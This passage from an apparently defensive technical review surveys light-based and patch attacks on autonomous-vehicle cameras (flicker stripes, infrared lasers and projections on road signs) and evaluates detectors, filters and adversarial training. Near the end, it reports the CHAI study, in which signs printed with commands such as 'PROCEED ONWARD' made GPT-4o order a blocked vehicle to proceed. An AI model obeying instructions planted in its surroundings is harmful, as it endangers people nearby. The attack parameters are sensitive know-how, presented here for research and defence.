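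To measure a flicker, the circuit must take more than two samples per cycle. With fewer, it would record a slower flicker than the real one, just as the camera shows a 180.5-hertz lamp dimming every two seconds. Flicker leaves strong stripes mainly at frequencies up to about one cycle per exposure, so the sampling rate should exceed two samples per exposure time. For an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, that is 4,000 samples a second. The surveillance camera that Köhler and colleagues tested had an exposure of 32 microseconds in sunshine, which would require about 62,500 samples a second. Recording the shape of short pulses requires a rate several times higher.

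Finding flicker is the easy part, because roads are full of it. Lamps on mains electricity flicker at twice the mains frequency, and Wittpahl and colleagues say that LED designers are free to choose almost any frequency above 90 hertz. No frequency therefore marks a lamp as hostile. Other clues are more promising:

- A dimmed LED usually repeats the same pulse at the same rate. Flicker whose pattern changes as the car gets closer would be suspicious.
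- A white lamp on a single circuit tends to brighten and dim in all colours together. A photodiode for each colour could reveal a lamp that varies them separately.
- An ordinary lamp does not react to the camera. If the camera shifts its frame timing slightly and the flicker shifts with it, someone is tracking the camera.

An ordinary lamp can flicker in sync with a camera, so synchronization alone doesn't prove an attack. In countries with 60-hertz mains, a lamp flickers 120 times a second, which is exactly four times per frame at 30 frames a second. An attack that uses a plain repeating pulse would also pass all three checks, so the detector would have to combine them with evidence of stripes in the picture.

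### Little light from a distant sign

A bare photodiode adds up light from every direction. A stop sign 75 centimetres across has an area of about half a square metre. If everything in view is equally bright, a sign that size 32 metres away supplies only about 0.016% of the light reaching a photodiode that faces it. Even if half of the sign's light flickered, the total would change by less than one part in 10,000.

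Random variation in the light does not rule out measuring the flicker with a separate sensor. In daylight of 10,000 lux, a sensor of one square millimetre receives about four billion photons in a tenth of a millisecond, and that number varies randomly by only about 16 parts in a million. But a headlamp or shop sign elsewhere in view could easily flicker more strongly than the road sign. At night there is less background light, but there are also far fewer photons and many more lamps.

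A lens helps by narrowing the photodiode's view. If the photodiode sees a cone only 5 degrees wide, the same sign fills about 8% of it, roughly 500 times as much as before. The car would then have to keep the photodiode pointed at the sign or carry an array of photodiodes.

Light aimed at the lens is much easier to measure because it does not have to reflect off a distant object. A photodiode close to the lens would receive a wide beam at almost full strength. Its readings could show which exposures the pulses had reached, which would help software select what to leave out. A narrow laser beam could still miss a photodiode that did not share the camera's optics.

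### Event cameras

An event camera has an array of pixels behind a lens, but it doesn't take frames. Each pixel sends a precisely timed report whenever its brightness changes by more than a set proportion, so the camera can locate flicker on a particular sign. The rest of the scene doesn't weaken the signal from a small, distant sign, because each pixel responds only to changes in its own light.

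Suppose that the threshold is a change of 15% and that a lamp makes the sign's brightness swing between 100 and 200. Each pixel would send four or five reports as the brightness doubles, and as many again as it halves. At 1,000 hertz, that is up to 10,000 reports a second from each pixel, and up to 100 million from a sign that covers 100 by 100 pixels, which could overload the connection or the computer. The pattern would be easy to recognise, however, because a flickering lamp triggers reports across the whole sign at once, over and over, whereas a moving edge triggers them once as it passes each pixel.

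The threshold also limits how faint a flicker an event camera can detect. With a threshold of 15%, the pixels produce no output if the light varies by less than about 7% above and below its average. Strong daylight could push the flicker from an attacker's lamp below that level, though stripes that faint are also less likely to change how the car reads a sign. An event camera's pixels respond more slowly in dim light, so it may miss fast flicker at night, when there is the least daylight to weaken the stripes. The car would also need a second lens, and software to match each event pixel to the right part of the main camera's picture.

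## Can infrared attacks be filtered out or recognised?

A global shutter removes the stripes that flickering light leaves in a picture, but it has no effect on steady infrared light. A longer exposure actually makes the spinning infrared display more effective. Defenders can use a filter to keep infrared off the sensor, or let it in and use software to recognise it in the picture.

### Why infrared light looks magenta

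Silicon produces an electrical signal when a photon has enough energy to free an electron. Photons with wavelengths up to about 1,100 nanometres can do this, well beyond the range of human vision. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, explain that a pixel measures how much light arrives but not its wavelength. It therefore responds to an infrared photon much as it does to a visible one.

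A colour camera has a red, green or blue filter over each pixel. These filters separate visible colours well but let some infrared through. Kühr and colleagues note that colour sensors typically have a local peak in sensitivity between about 800 and 900 nanometres.

The false colour depends on how much infrared each colour filter passes and on the camera's white balance. Suppose an infrared lamp adds 50 to each of the red, green and blue values. Cameras usually amplify red and blue more than green to make daylight look neutral. If the camera multiplies red by 1.8 and blue by 1.6 and leaves green unchanged, the added values become 90, 50 and 80, and the object takes on a magenta tint. Other sensors and settings make it red, purple or orange. In outdoor tests by Sato and colleagues, one camera recorded the same kind of laser light as orange in bright surroundings and violet in dim ones.

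### Which cars lack the filter?

Most colour cameras have an infrared-cut filter because infrared light would add false colours to ordinary pictures. One reason to leave the filter out of a car's camera is that it blocks light that could help at night. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, add that filters cost money and make lane markings harder to detect.

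Manufacturers seldom say which of their cameras have filters. The most direct evidence about a production car is from November 2021, when *I Can See the Light* (Wang, 2021) reported tests in which a Tesla Model 3's camera responded to infrared. Sato and colleagues cite those tests and write that, to the best of their knowledge, Model 3 cameras lack the filter. The evidence is almost five years old and covers only one model, whose cameras may have changed since.

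Zimmer and colleagues also list Mobileye and Mercedes among the companies that choose infrared-sensitive cameras, and name a recent camera module from e-con Systems that has no infrared filter. They did not test any of these companies' vehicles. Some automotive cameras do have filters, since Sato and colleagues removed one from an automotive camera before attacking it. A laboratory could test a current car for a filter by shining an infrared lamp on a test chart and seeing whether the chart brightens in the car's recordings.

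### From false traffic lights to altered signs

The 2021 attack, known as ICSL, aims infrared light at the camera itself. The light appears magenta in the picture, and Wang used it to create fake traffic lights and objects that people at the scene could not see. It also disrupted the software that maps the surroundings and locates the car on that map. Such software follows distinctive points from frame to frame and can treat spots of infrared light as fixed points in the scene. Wang tested the attack on the Tesla and a commercial-grade self-driving platform.

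The three later attacks target road signs. Sato and colleagues reflected an infrared laser off part of a sign, which put a coloured spot in the camera's picture. They counted the attack as successful if the model misread the sign or failed to detect it. Their main camera was an automotive one that Apollo also uses. Indoors, with that camera three metres from the sign, the attack succeeded every time against all the models they tried. On three other cameras, the success rate was 90% or higher.

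The attack depended on the spot's position, and succeeded in at most 20% of trials when the researchers placed the spot at random on a stop sign. Brighter surroundings also weakened the attack. A spot designed for a stop sign at 100 lux, roughly the light in a dim corridor, worked much less well above 230 lux. But on a white speed limit sign, where the spot stood out more, the attack still worked every time at 300 lux.

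For the driving tests, the researchers approached the signs from 12 metres away, at up to 13 km/h. With the main camera, the lowest share of misread frames was 80.5%, for a stop sign in daylight. Speed limit signs were more vulnerable, with at least 99% of frames misread by day and by night.

Zimmer and colleagues used an infrared lamp to project a pattern over the whole sign, which gave them enough control to choose how the sign was misread. They tried to lower a speed limit, raise one, turn a stop sign into a speed limit, cause any error at all, and hide a sign completely. Indoors, at about 1,000 lux, all ten patterns for each aim worked. Outdoors in similar light, nine of ten patterns lowered the speed limit, eight of ten raised it, and all the patterns for the other three aims worked. Most tests used a Sony sensor without a filter. When the researchers tried to lower the speed limit with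 a second, automotive camera, nine of ten patterns worked.

The spinning display by Kühr and colleagues puts a bright shape in front of part of the sign. They filmed it from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres with a Sony sensor that had no filter, and ran 12 models on the frames. They had used only two of those models to choose the display's position, so the results from the other ten show how well the attack works on models that weren't used to position it.

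This attack worked better when the camera was farther from the sign. When the display showed a full circle in front of a stop sign 20 metres away, 10 of the 12 models got every frame wrong, although one of them also performed poorly at that distance with the display's LEDs off. At 5 metres, 8 of the 12 got every frame right. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in about a third of a second, so a correct reading at that distance may come too late.

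The three sign studies also tested moving cameras:

| Study | Approach | Speed | Frames in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, main camera | From 12 m, outdoors, day and night | 5–13 km/h | 80.5–100% |
| Zimmer and colleagues | From 30 m, outdoors | 10 and 30 km/h | 79.8–99.4% |
| Kühr and colleagues | From 30 m, indoor car park | Up to 10 km/h | 23–98% |

The last row covers seven models over five drives, and most of its range comes from differences between models. One model misread 23% to 60% of frames, while another misread 74% to 98%.

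Strong daylight limits all three attacks. In simulations by Zimmer and colleagues, the attack that made a stop sign register as a speed limit sign succeeded in 69% of cases at 2,000 lux but only 15% at 4,000, which is far dimmer than direct sunlight. Sato and colleagues say their attack would probably need a class 4 laser, the most hazardous class, to work in strong sunshine. The spinning display fails in bright light because the camera's exposure is too short to record a full turn.

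### How much protection does a filter give?

An infrared-cut filter reduces the attacker's light before the sensor records it. If infrared light adds 100 to the pixel values on part of a sign, a filter that passes 1% of it reduces the addition to 1. To restore the original effect, the attacker needs about a hundred times as much light, or about a thousand times as much if the filter passes only 0.1%.

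Sunlight contains infrared too, which makes the protection slightly weaker than this. Suppose half of an unfiltered camera's signal comes from the infrared in sunlight. The filter removes that half, and the camera doubles its exposure or gain to compensate, which also doubles the signal from the attacker's remaining light. The attacker then needs about 50 times as much light instead of 100.

Even a fiftyfold increase is a serious obstacle. Light from a lamp with a spreading beam weakens with the square of the distance, so a lamp of the same power would have to be about seven times closer to the sign. A lamp five metres away would have to move to about 70 centimetres, where people could easily see it. A laser beam spreads much less, so moving it closer gains little, and the attacker would need a far more powerful laser.

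Kühr and colleagues tested the same Sony sensor with and without a filter. Without it, both models misread every picture of the sign behind the display. With it, both read every picture correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%, and the display's pattern was no longer visible. A second test with a different pattern gave the same result. The researchers do not state how much infrared the filter passed, so the test does not show how much brighter the display would have to be for the attack to succeed again.

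A filter also has to cover the right wavelengths. Sato and colleagues tried lasers at 780, 830 and 980 nm, and all three worked every time on an unfiltered camera. A filter that started blocking at 850 nm would leave the 780 and 830 nm lasers almost untouched. A filter with a gap for the car's own infrared lamp would also let through an attacker's light at that wavelength. Infrared light closest to the visible range is the hardest to block without dimming the reds in the picture, but people are also most likely to notice it, as a faint red glow.

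An infrared filter doesn't stop attacks that use visible light. Kühr and colleagues built a version of their display with coloured LEDs. In front of a stop sign, blue, cyan and magenta circles caused errors in every frame at all four distances. But people can see those circles, so a filter at least makes the attacker give up the main advantage of infrared.

### What would the camera lose at night?

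Zimmer and colleagues call infrared filters infeasible because they impair the camera in poor light and would be expensive to fit. They point out that Tesla alone sold more than 600,000 electric cars in the United States in 2023, each with several cameras. Cost is a good argument against refitting cars already on the road, but a much weaker one against using filters in new cars, since ordinary cameras already come with them.

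The loss of night vision is a more serious objection, which Sato et al. and Kühr et al. also raise. None of the three studies measured this loss, but it probably depends heavily on what lights the road. White LED headlamps and street lamps give off almost no near infrared, so a filter would remove little useful light under them. It would remove more under halogen lamps, which give off a lot. A car with its own infrared lamp would lose nearly all of that lamp's benefit.

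Researchers could measure the loss by driving the same roads at night with two cameras, identical except that one has an infrared filter, and comparing how far away each system detects pedestrians and lane markings. Manufacturers need these figures to weigh the risk of an infrared attack against the risk that the system detects a pedestrian too late.

Zimmer and colleagues also tried covering the sign with a film that absorbs infrared, instead of changing the camera. The film did more harm than good because it made the sign considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

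### Switching the filter or adding a camera

Many security cameras slide an infrared-blocking filter over the sensor by day and move it aside at night. On a car, this would give natural colours and block infrared attacks in daylight, but it would leave the camera exposed at night, when an attacker needs the least light to compete with the surroundings. The spinning display works mainly at dawn and at night, so the filter might be out of the way whenever that attack was possible. Some new sensors that Zimmer and colleagues mention would have the same weakness, because they promise accurate colours by day but stay sensitive to infrared at night.

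A car could instead move the filter into place briefly whenever it detects a sign. Road signs are among the easiest things to see at night, because their reflective surface sends the headlamps' light back towards the car. A filtered camera may therefore be able to read them even if it would miss a pedestrian in dark clothing. But the filter would have to move within the second or two that a sign is in view, thousands of times a year, and the camera would see less well in the dark each time.

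A second camera with a permanent filter avoids this problem. The unfiltered camera could detect people and obstacles while the filtered one reads signs and traffic lights. Software could also compare their readings. In the filter test by Kühr and colleagues, every picture from the unfiltered sensor was misread and every picture from the filtered sensor was read correctly, so a comparison would have exposed the attack every time.

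Software can also detect infrared more directly by aligning the two pictures and matching their brightness. Anything then much brighter in the unfiltered picture must be reflecting or emitting infrared. A sign with a sharply bounded infrared patch would be suspicious, while one that was evenly brighter might be reflecting sunlight. Some sensors could do this with a single lens, because they have a fourth kind of pixel that mainly records infrared. Software can subtract that signal from the colour pixels, but not where the attacker's light is strong enough to push those pixels to their maximum value.

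A second, filtered camera adds cost and has to produce a usable picture in the dark. Sato, Zimmer and Kühr and their colleagues tested neither this setup nor a switchable filter. The case for a second camera is still fairly strong, because it relies on the same physical effect as the filter test and preserves the first camera's night vision.

### Recognising infrared in the picture

Software can protect existing cars that lack a filter, without hardware changes. The four studies each proposed a detector that relies on a different property of the light.

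According to Sato and colleagues, the detector for the ICSL attack checks whether a traffic light is real by looking for a reflection on the road, which a street light produces and the attacker's infrared source does not. It also compares the colours of the reflections. The detector could raise false alarms when traffic hides the road below a real signal, or when daylight makes the reflection too faint to see. It can't protect road signs, which normally give off no light of their own.

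Sato and colleagues based their own detector on speckle, a grainy pattern of bright and dark spots that appears when laser light hits a rough surface. The spots form because light waves scattered from different points on the surface reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others. The detector first selects the parts of the sign whose colours match the false colours the camera is known to produce. It then separates fine detail from smooth areas and raises an alarm if more than 1% of the region it examines contains fine detail.

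The researchers tested it on 75 attacked and 75 clean pictures taken by day, and the same number of each taken at night. By day it caught 96% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 2 of the 75 clean pictures (2.7%). At night it caught 92% and raised false alarms on 5 of the 75 (6.7%). The paper's introduction gives the 96% from the day test alongside the 6.7% from the night test.

At 30 frames a second, a rate of 6.7% means about two false alarms for every second that a sign is in view. That rate comes from 5 alarms in 75 pictures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. All the pictures came from the same outdoor experiments and a single camera, which also supplied the detector's colour ranges. On another camera, or under street lamps of a different colour, the detector might look for the wrong colours. Distance and motion blur could also smooth out the grain.

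Zimmer and colleagues note that their lamp does not produce strong speckle because it is not a laser. Their detector therefore counts the separate regions in the image of the sign. It finds them with Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines regions in a picture, and raises an alarm if there are too many. A normal sign has a few clear regions, but the projected pattern breaks its surface into many small ones.

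This worked well when the camera stood still, but less well from a moving car:

| Detector | Test | Attacks caught | False alarms | Clean pictures tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues (colour and grain) | Day | 96% | 2.7% | 75 |
| Sato and colleagues (colour and grain) | Night | 92% | 6.7% | 75 |
| Zimmer and colleagues (number of shapes) | Camera standing still | 98% | 0% | 54 |
| Zimmer and colleagues (number of shapes) | Moving car | 75% | 3.4% | 476 |
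| Kühr and colleagues (colour around a bright area) | Eight test cases | 55–99% | Below 0.01% | About 27,000 |

Many of the signs seen from the moving car were up to 30 metres away and too small for the software to separate their shapes reliably. The best alarm threshold also changed, from 22 shapes to 9, so a car would need a rule that depends on the size of the sign in the picture. The researchers chose and tested each threshold on the same pictures, so their results are probably somewhat optimistic.

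The detector by Kühr and colleagues looks for a coloured fringe around white areas of the picture. The centre of their display is so bright that red, green and blue all reach their maximum value, and it appears white. Around it, on their sensor, more red and blue pixels than green ones come close to the maximum, which tints the fringe magenta. The detector finds each white area, counts the very bright pixels of each colour in and around it, and raises an alarm if both red and blue outnumber green.

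The detector raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 clean pictures. But these were frames from videos of a few test scenes, so they were far less varied than 27,000 pictures from ordinary roads would be. The detection rate ranged from 55% for one of the smaller displays to 99% for a stop sign at night. The detector caught 98% of attacks with an even smaller portable display, so small size alone does not explain the misses.

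A detection rate of 55% per frame might be enough if the misses occurred at random, because the chance of missing the display in ten successive frames would be about 0.03%. But if the detector misses every frame at a particular distance or brightness, extra frames don't help. The published rates do not show which case is closer to the truth.

Ordinary lights could also cause false alarms in the colour-based detectors. A purple shop sign could trigger the rule by Kühr and colleagues, and so could a harmless infrared lamp, such as those that light up number plates for roadside cameras. A brake light should not, because its fringe is red but not blue. Limiting alarms to infrared on road signs would avoid many of these false alarms, but not when a sign happens to stand in the beam of a harmless infrared lamp.

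Each detector also relies on features of one particular attack. A single bright circle adds only a few shapes to a sign, so the shape counter could easily miss the spinning display. That display uses LEDs, so it lacks the strong speckle that Sato and colleagues look for. The lamp used by Zimmer and colleagues may not create the saturated white area that the third detector depends on. A car could run all three detectors, but their false alarms would add up.

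None of the three sign studies reports testing its detector against an adaptive attack. Sato and colleagues set aside earlier detectors of unusual patterns because adaptive attacks can defeat them, but their own detector also searches for an unusual pattern. A filter is harder to evade with an adaptive attack because it dims the attacker's infrared light whatever its pattern.

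## Do defences against printed patches also work against light?

Researchers have proposed many defences against printed patches, and a defender might hope to reuse them against light. Most either find the patch in the picture and remove it before the model processes the rest, or train the model on attacked pictures until it handles them correctly.

### Finding a patch by its entropy

A printed adversarial patch often looks like a dense jumble of colours. Jedi, a defence that Tarchoun and colleagues published in 2023, measures this with entropy. For a small window of the picture, the entropy in bits is

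H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of the window's pixels with brightness i, and the sum runs over every brightness level in the window. The entropy is 0 if all the pixels are equally bright, 1 bit if half are black and half are white, and 8 bits if they are spread evenly over all 256 levels.

*SpaNN* (2025) sets out a version of Jedi that raises an alarm:

1. It slides a window across the picture and makes a map of the entropy at each position.
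2. It calculates a threshold from this map and from the entropy of clean pictures, then discards everything below the threshold.
3. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a compressed version, completes the remaining fragments into whole patch regions.
4. Software fills in those regions.
5. The model classifies both the original and the repaired picture. If the two answers differ, Jedi reports an attack.

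The last step should prevent many false alarms. Foliage can also have high entropy, but filling in some leaves behind a stop sign is unlikely to change the model's output.

According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Jedi detected 90% of patches on average and corrected up to 94% of successful attacks. Jedi examines only the picture, so the existing model doesn't need retraining.

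### Learning what a patch looks like

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, replaced the entropy rule with a neural network that estimates, for every pixel, the probability that the pixel belongs to a patch. The researchers first trained the network on 55,000 pictures containing patches designed to mislead an object detector. They then trained it on patches designed to fool the network itself, so that an attacker could not easily hide a patch from it.

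A second step fills gaps in the network's output, on the assumption that the patch is a square of one of a few sizes. It compares every possible square with the pixels that the network marked. If the two disagree on no more than a set share of the square's area, it adds the whole square to the final mask. For example, if the share is 20% and the real patch measures 100 by 100 pixels, the network can get up to 2,000 pixels wrong and the mask will still cover the entire patch. For patches of unknown shape, the mask also includes everything the network marked. Software then blacks out the masked pixels and passes the picture to the object detector.

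Liu and colleagues measured the effect with average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that is higher when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, their detector scored 49.0% without an attack. Patches of 100 by 100 pixels reduced the score to about 14%, and the defence brought it back up to 45.0%. The defence did not lower the score on pictures without patches.

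On photographs of real printed patches, the defence cut the targeted attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%. The patches rarely worked even without it, and the researchers had trained the network on pictures from the same collection.

### A cheaper statistical test

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) returned to a statistical rule in *PatchBlock*. An ordinary processor can apply the rule while a graphics chip runs the model. PatchBlock cuts the picture into pieces about 50 pixels across and calculates the mutual information between each piece and its neighbours. Mutual information measures how much the pixel values in one piece reveal about those in another, and it is unusually high for pieces that overlap a patch.

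PatchBlock ranks the pieces by how unusual they are, using an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that separates unusual data points from the rest in a few steps. It then simplifies the most unusual pieces, keeping 85% to 90% of their information, which is meant to remove the part that misleads the model. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers on ImageNet photographs, tested on a laptop with a well-known patch from 2017.

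| Classifier | No patch | Patch | Patch, with PatchBlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 75.4% | 0.45% | 62.05% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.45% | 3.0% | 68.65% |
| ViT-16 | 83.85% | 0% | 77.90% |

The "no patch" figures appear to come from classifiers running without PatchBlock. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say PatchBlock reduces accuracy on clean pictures only minimally, but these figures do not measure that loss. The loss matters because PatchBlock selects pieces by rank, so it alters part of every picture, including clean ones. The researchers also report no results for patches redesigned to evade PatchBlock.

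In a test with a person detector, PatchBlock raised the score under attack from 14.28% to 92.86% on one set of pictures and from 17.07% to 100% on another. The test may have been very small, since 14.28% and 92.86% match 2/14 and 13/14.

PatchBlock needs little computing power but is slow for a car. It took 782 milliseconds to process a picture for the person detector on a Jetson Orin, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 11 metres in that time. GhostBuster ran in 24 milliseconds on a computer from the same family.

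### Eleven defences under the same attacks

Each of these defences was tested on a different choice of patches and models, so their published scores are hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on the same task, which was finding people in photographs. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, and pasted these into 94,000 pictures. The table gives the average precision of seven of the options against patches meant to hide people. The last column gives the lowest score for any combination of attack and detector.

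| Defence | Approach | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | |
| NutNet | Finds areas unlike those in clean pictures | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Outlines regions and looks for ones that don't belong | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches as if they were objects | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| Local gradients smoothing | Smooths areas with abrupt changes | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Segment and Complete | Marks patch pixels, then completes a square | 60.9% | 20.6% |
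| Jedi | Looks for high entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |

Jedi nearly doubles the undefended score, as does Segment and Complete, but the other four defences do much better. One of those four, local gradients smoothing, dates from 2019 and is the oldest in the table. PAD needs about 30 seconds per picture, so a car could not use it.

A defence that locates patches more accurately does not always stop more attacks. NAPGuard marked the patches' positions most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at marking them. Jedi's 90% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it protects a model.

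The defences were also less effective against patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. Segment and Complete raised average precision by 12.2 points against a conventional patch attack but made no difference against a natural-looking one. NAPGuard's gain fell from 42.6 points to 7.8. Part of this gap arises because the natural-looking patches did less damage, which left the defences less to recover. The undefended detectors still scored 73.5% against them, compared with 36.6% against the conventional patches.

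Earlier researchers thought natural-looking patches were harder to defend against because their fine detail was less conspicuous. Zheng and colleagues measured the fine detail and found little difference between the two kinds of patch. They argue that natural-looking patches differ as a group from the patches used to train the defences. When they retrained Segment and Complete on their more varied collection, its score against a type of patch missing from that collection rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. The same retraining raised the score of another defence, Ad-YOLO, only from 18.3% to 22.4% on that type.

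Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured the same problem more directly. They trained simple detectors to label a whole picture as clean or patched, using ten digital patches on photographs from ImageNet and COCO. When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best detector was 99.0% accurate on ImageNet and 99.3% on COCO. When they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy fell to 76.9% and 79.9%. Random noise like that produced by cameras lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 points. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect results on familiar patches can give "a false sense of security". Their accuracy figures combine missed patches and false alarms, so they do not show how often such a detector would raise a false alarm on an ordinary drive.

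### Training the model on attacks

A defence that looks for patches has to recognise an attack before it can help. Adversarial training avoids this step by changing the model itself. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average error small. Adversarial training instead makes the error small on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

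Here x is a picture, y is the correct answer, f is the model, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part searches this set for the change, δ, that increases the penalty most. The outer part then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty on the altered picture. Training alternates between the two many thousands of times.

Training gives no assurance about changes outside Δ, the set of changes it covers. Much of the earlier work allowed tiny changes to every pixel, which a sticker can't produce. Training on patches alone is more realistic, but it may protect the model only against patches.

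Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combined the two. Their method prepares each training picture as follows:

1. It places a square patch at a random position inside an object's box, with a 50% chance for each object. If the patch were always in the same place, the model could use it as a clue to where the box lies.
2. It divides the patch into 64 small squares and calculates how strongly the pixels in each one affect the penalty. It keeps the 32 squares with the strongest effect.
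3. It changes the pixels in those squares by up to 64 of 255 brightness levels, in whichever direction increases the penalty.
4. It also changes every pixel in the whole picture, but by at most 4 levels.

A single calculation produces both the changes to the picture and the update to the model, so the training takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

The faint image-wide changes are meant to prepare the model for attacks that cover a large area. Using bigger patches instead can hide so much of the object that the model has little left to learn from. When Li and colleagues doubled the patch's width in one comparison, average precision against a patterned outfit fell from 50.8% to 24.6%.

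The researchers tested their method mainly on detecting people. The attacks, all adaptive, were a printed patch and two patterns for whole outfits, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The researchers tested the patch on photographs and the outfits on computer-generated people, so the table has two columns for clean pictures.

| Defence | Clean photographs | Patch | Clean generated scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
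|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.2% | 57.1% | 85.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Training on faint image-wide changes | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT lowered the score on clean photographs by less than one point and gave the best protection against all three attacks. Neither part of its training was enough to do this alone. A model trained only on patches scored 35.4% against the patch, slightly worse than with no defence, and less than 2% against the outfits.

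The outfits almost entirely defeated both of the defences, Jedi and Segment and Complete. These attacks are adaptive. They also cover most of the person, so a defence that removes the pattern removes most of what the detector needs to recognise the person.

The gains were smaller on some other models. With DN-DETR, a newer type of detector, PBCAT scored 56.8% against AdvCaT but only 16.8% against AdvTexture. The evidence from real clothing consists of four videos, in which the trained model detected the person in most frames.

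### Stripes do not look like a patch

Zheng, Li and Chattopadhyay and their colleagues tested their defences against patches and clothing patterns, not light, so we can only infer from how the defences work how effective they would be against light.

Entropy might reveal strong stripes. If flickering light makes an evenly coloured part of a sign brighten from 100 to 200 over 33 rows, a window 30 rows high contains about 30 equally common brightness levels, which gives an entropy of 4.9 bits. Slight camera noise fills in the levels between them and could raise this to about 6.5 bits. Without the stripe, the same noise would give only 2 or 3 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a smooth gradient can score almost as high as a jumble.

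Fainter stripes would be harder to find. If the brightness rose only from 100 to 110, the entropy would stay below 4 bits, which is normal for a street scene. The centre of the spinning infrared display, by contrast, is so bright that every pixel reaches the maximum value. The entropy there is zero, so Jedi would probably detect the edge at most.

The square-completion step in Segment and Complete is poorly suited to stripes. A stripe 33 rows high and 300 pixels wide has 9,900 pixels. The largest square that Liu and colleagues allowed, 125 pixels wide, can cover at most 4,125 of them. The stripe and the square would then differ at 17,275 pixels, more than the 15,625 in the square. No square would qualify, and the defence would have to rely on a network trained to recognise opaque patches.

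PatchBlock could respond to stripes, because they make neighbouring pieces of a picture resemble one another. But it also depends on the attacked pieces being rare within the picture. A striped sign might therefore stand out in a picture of a whole street, but not in a close crop of the sign, where every piece is striped.

### Removing the light without removing the sign

Even if one of these defences noticed the stripes, masking the whole striped area would erase the stop sign, and the car would miss it instead of misreading it. Zheng and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with printed patches. The defences located large patches more easily than small ones, but were less able to restore detection of the people behind the large ones.

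Unlike a sticker, stripes from a lamp leave the surface visible. Within each row of the image, a white lamp brightens the letters and the background by the same factor, at least before the camera adjusts the picture. A better repair would estimate that factor for each row and divide by it. GhostBuster's restorer learns to do something similar from examples.

Removal is more promising against a few light attacks. In bright sunshine, a very short laser pulse aimed at the lens can leave a band only about two pixel rows high, which software could fill from the rows above and below with little loss. The infrared spot that Sato and colleagues put on a sign is also compact, like a patch, so a network trained on pictures of such spots could probably locate it. Whether the model could then read the sign would depend on what the spot had covered.

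Dim surroundings would be the hardest test for these defences. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and photographed them with a phone at five light levels. In brighter light, the patches were less effective and the defences worked better. Light-based attacks are also strongest in the dark, so a defence's success against a printed patch in daylight would be weak evidence that it could protect a camera from an attacker's lamp at night.

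### Could a model learn to ignore the light?

Adversarial training looks more promising because it does not have to locate or erase anything. But PBCAT's existing training does not cover stripes. For an object in a square box, it strongly changes about 8% of the area and the rest by no more than 4 levels, whereas stripes can change most of a sign by up to 100 levels.

PBCAT gave useful protection against the patterned outfits even though they also fell outside that training, so some protection against stripes is plausible. But Li and colleagues measured whether a detector could find a person, which is a coarser task than telling a 30 from an 80 on a speed limit sign. A model could find every striped sign and still misread the number.

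Training the model on stripes would be more direct. Δ would then contain only pictures that a flickering lamp can produce, which are the ambient image plus the lamp image multiplied by g(y), as in the earlier formula. The inner search would look for the most harmful g, and would be far smaller than the search for a printed pattern. On a sign 300 pixels high and wide, a coloured pattern has 270,000 values to choose, while a lamp with three colours has at most 900, one for each row and colour. Neighbouring rows also share most of their exposure, which restricts the choice further.

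A classifier trained on simulated stripes could do much worse on real ones, as GhostBuster's neural network did. The researchers would have to test the classifier on recordings of real lamps. They would also have to train it separately on infrared spots and projected patterns, which the formula for stripes does not describe.

### When the attack is in the words

Some signs mislead a model through the meaning of their words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together and can give a robot its next command. They blocked the path of a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the vehicle to proceed in 4.3% of trials. This rose to 87.8% with a printed command on the blocking vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside the path. InternVL, an open model, was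 less susceptible, with rates of 17.4% without a sign, 54.3% with one on the blocking vehicle and 42.1% with one beside the path. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but cited the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that it was safe to continue. Removing unusual pixels does not solve this problem, because the attack works through legible words. Blocking all text would also hide real road signs and the boards that road workers hold up. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation, but they leave the design of such a defence to future work.

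## What do certified defences guarantee?

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated class can change the output on a given input. Testing can't guarantee this, because a defence that passes every test its designers tried can still fail against a new patch. For patches, the class usually contains every square patch up to a stated size, with any pattern, at any position in the picture. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence.

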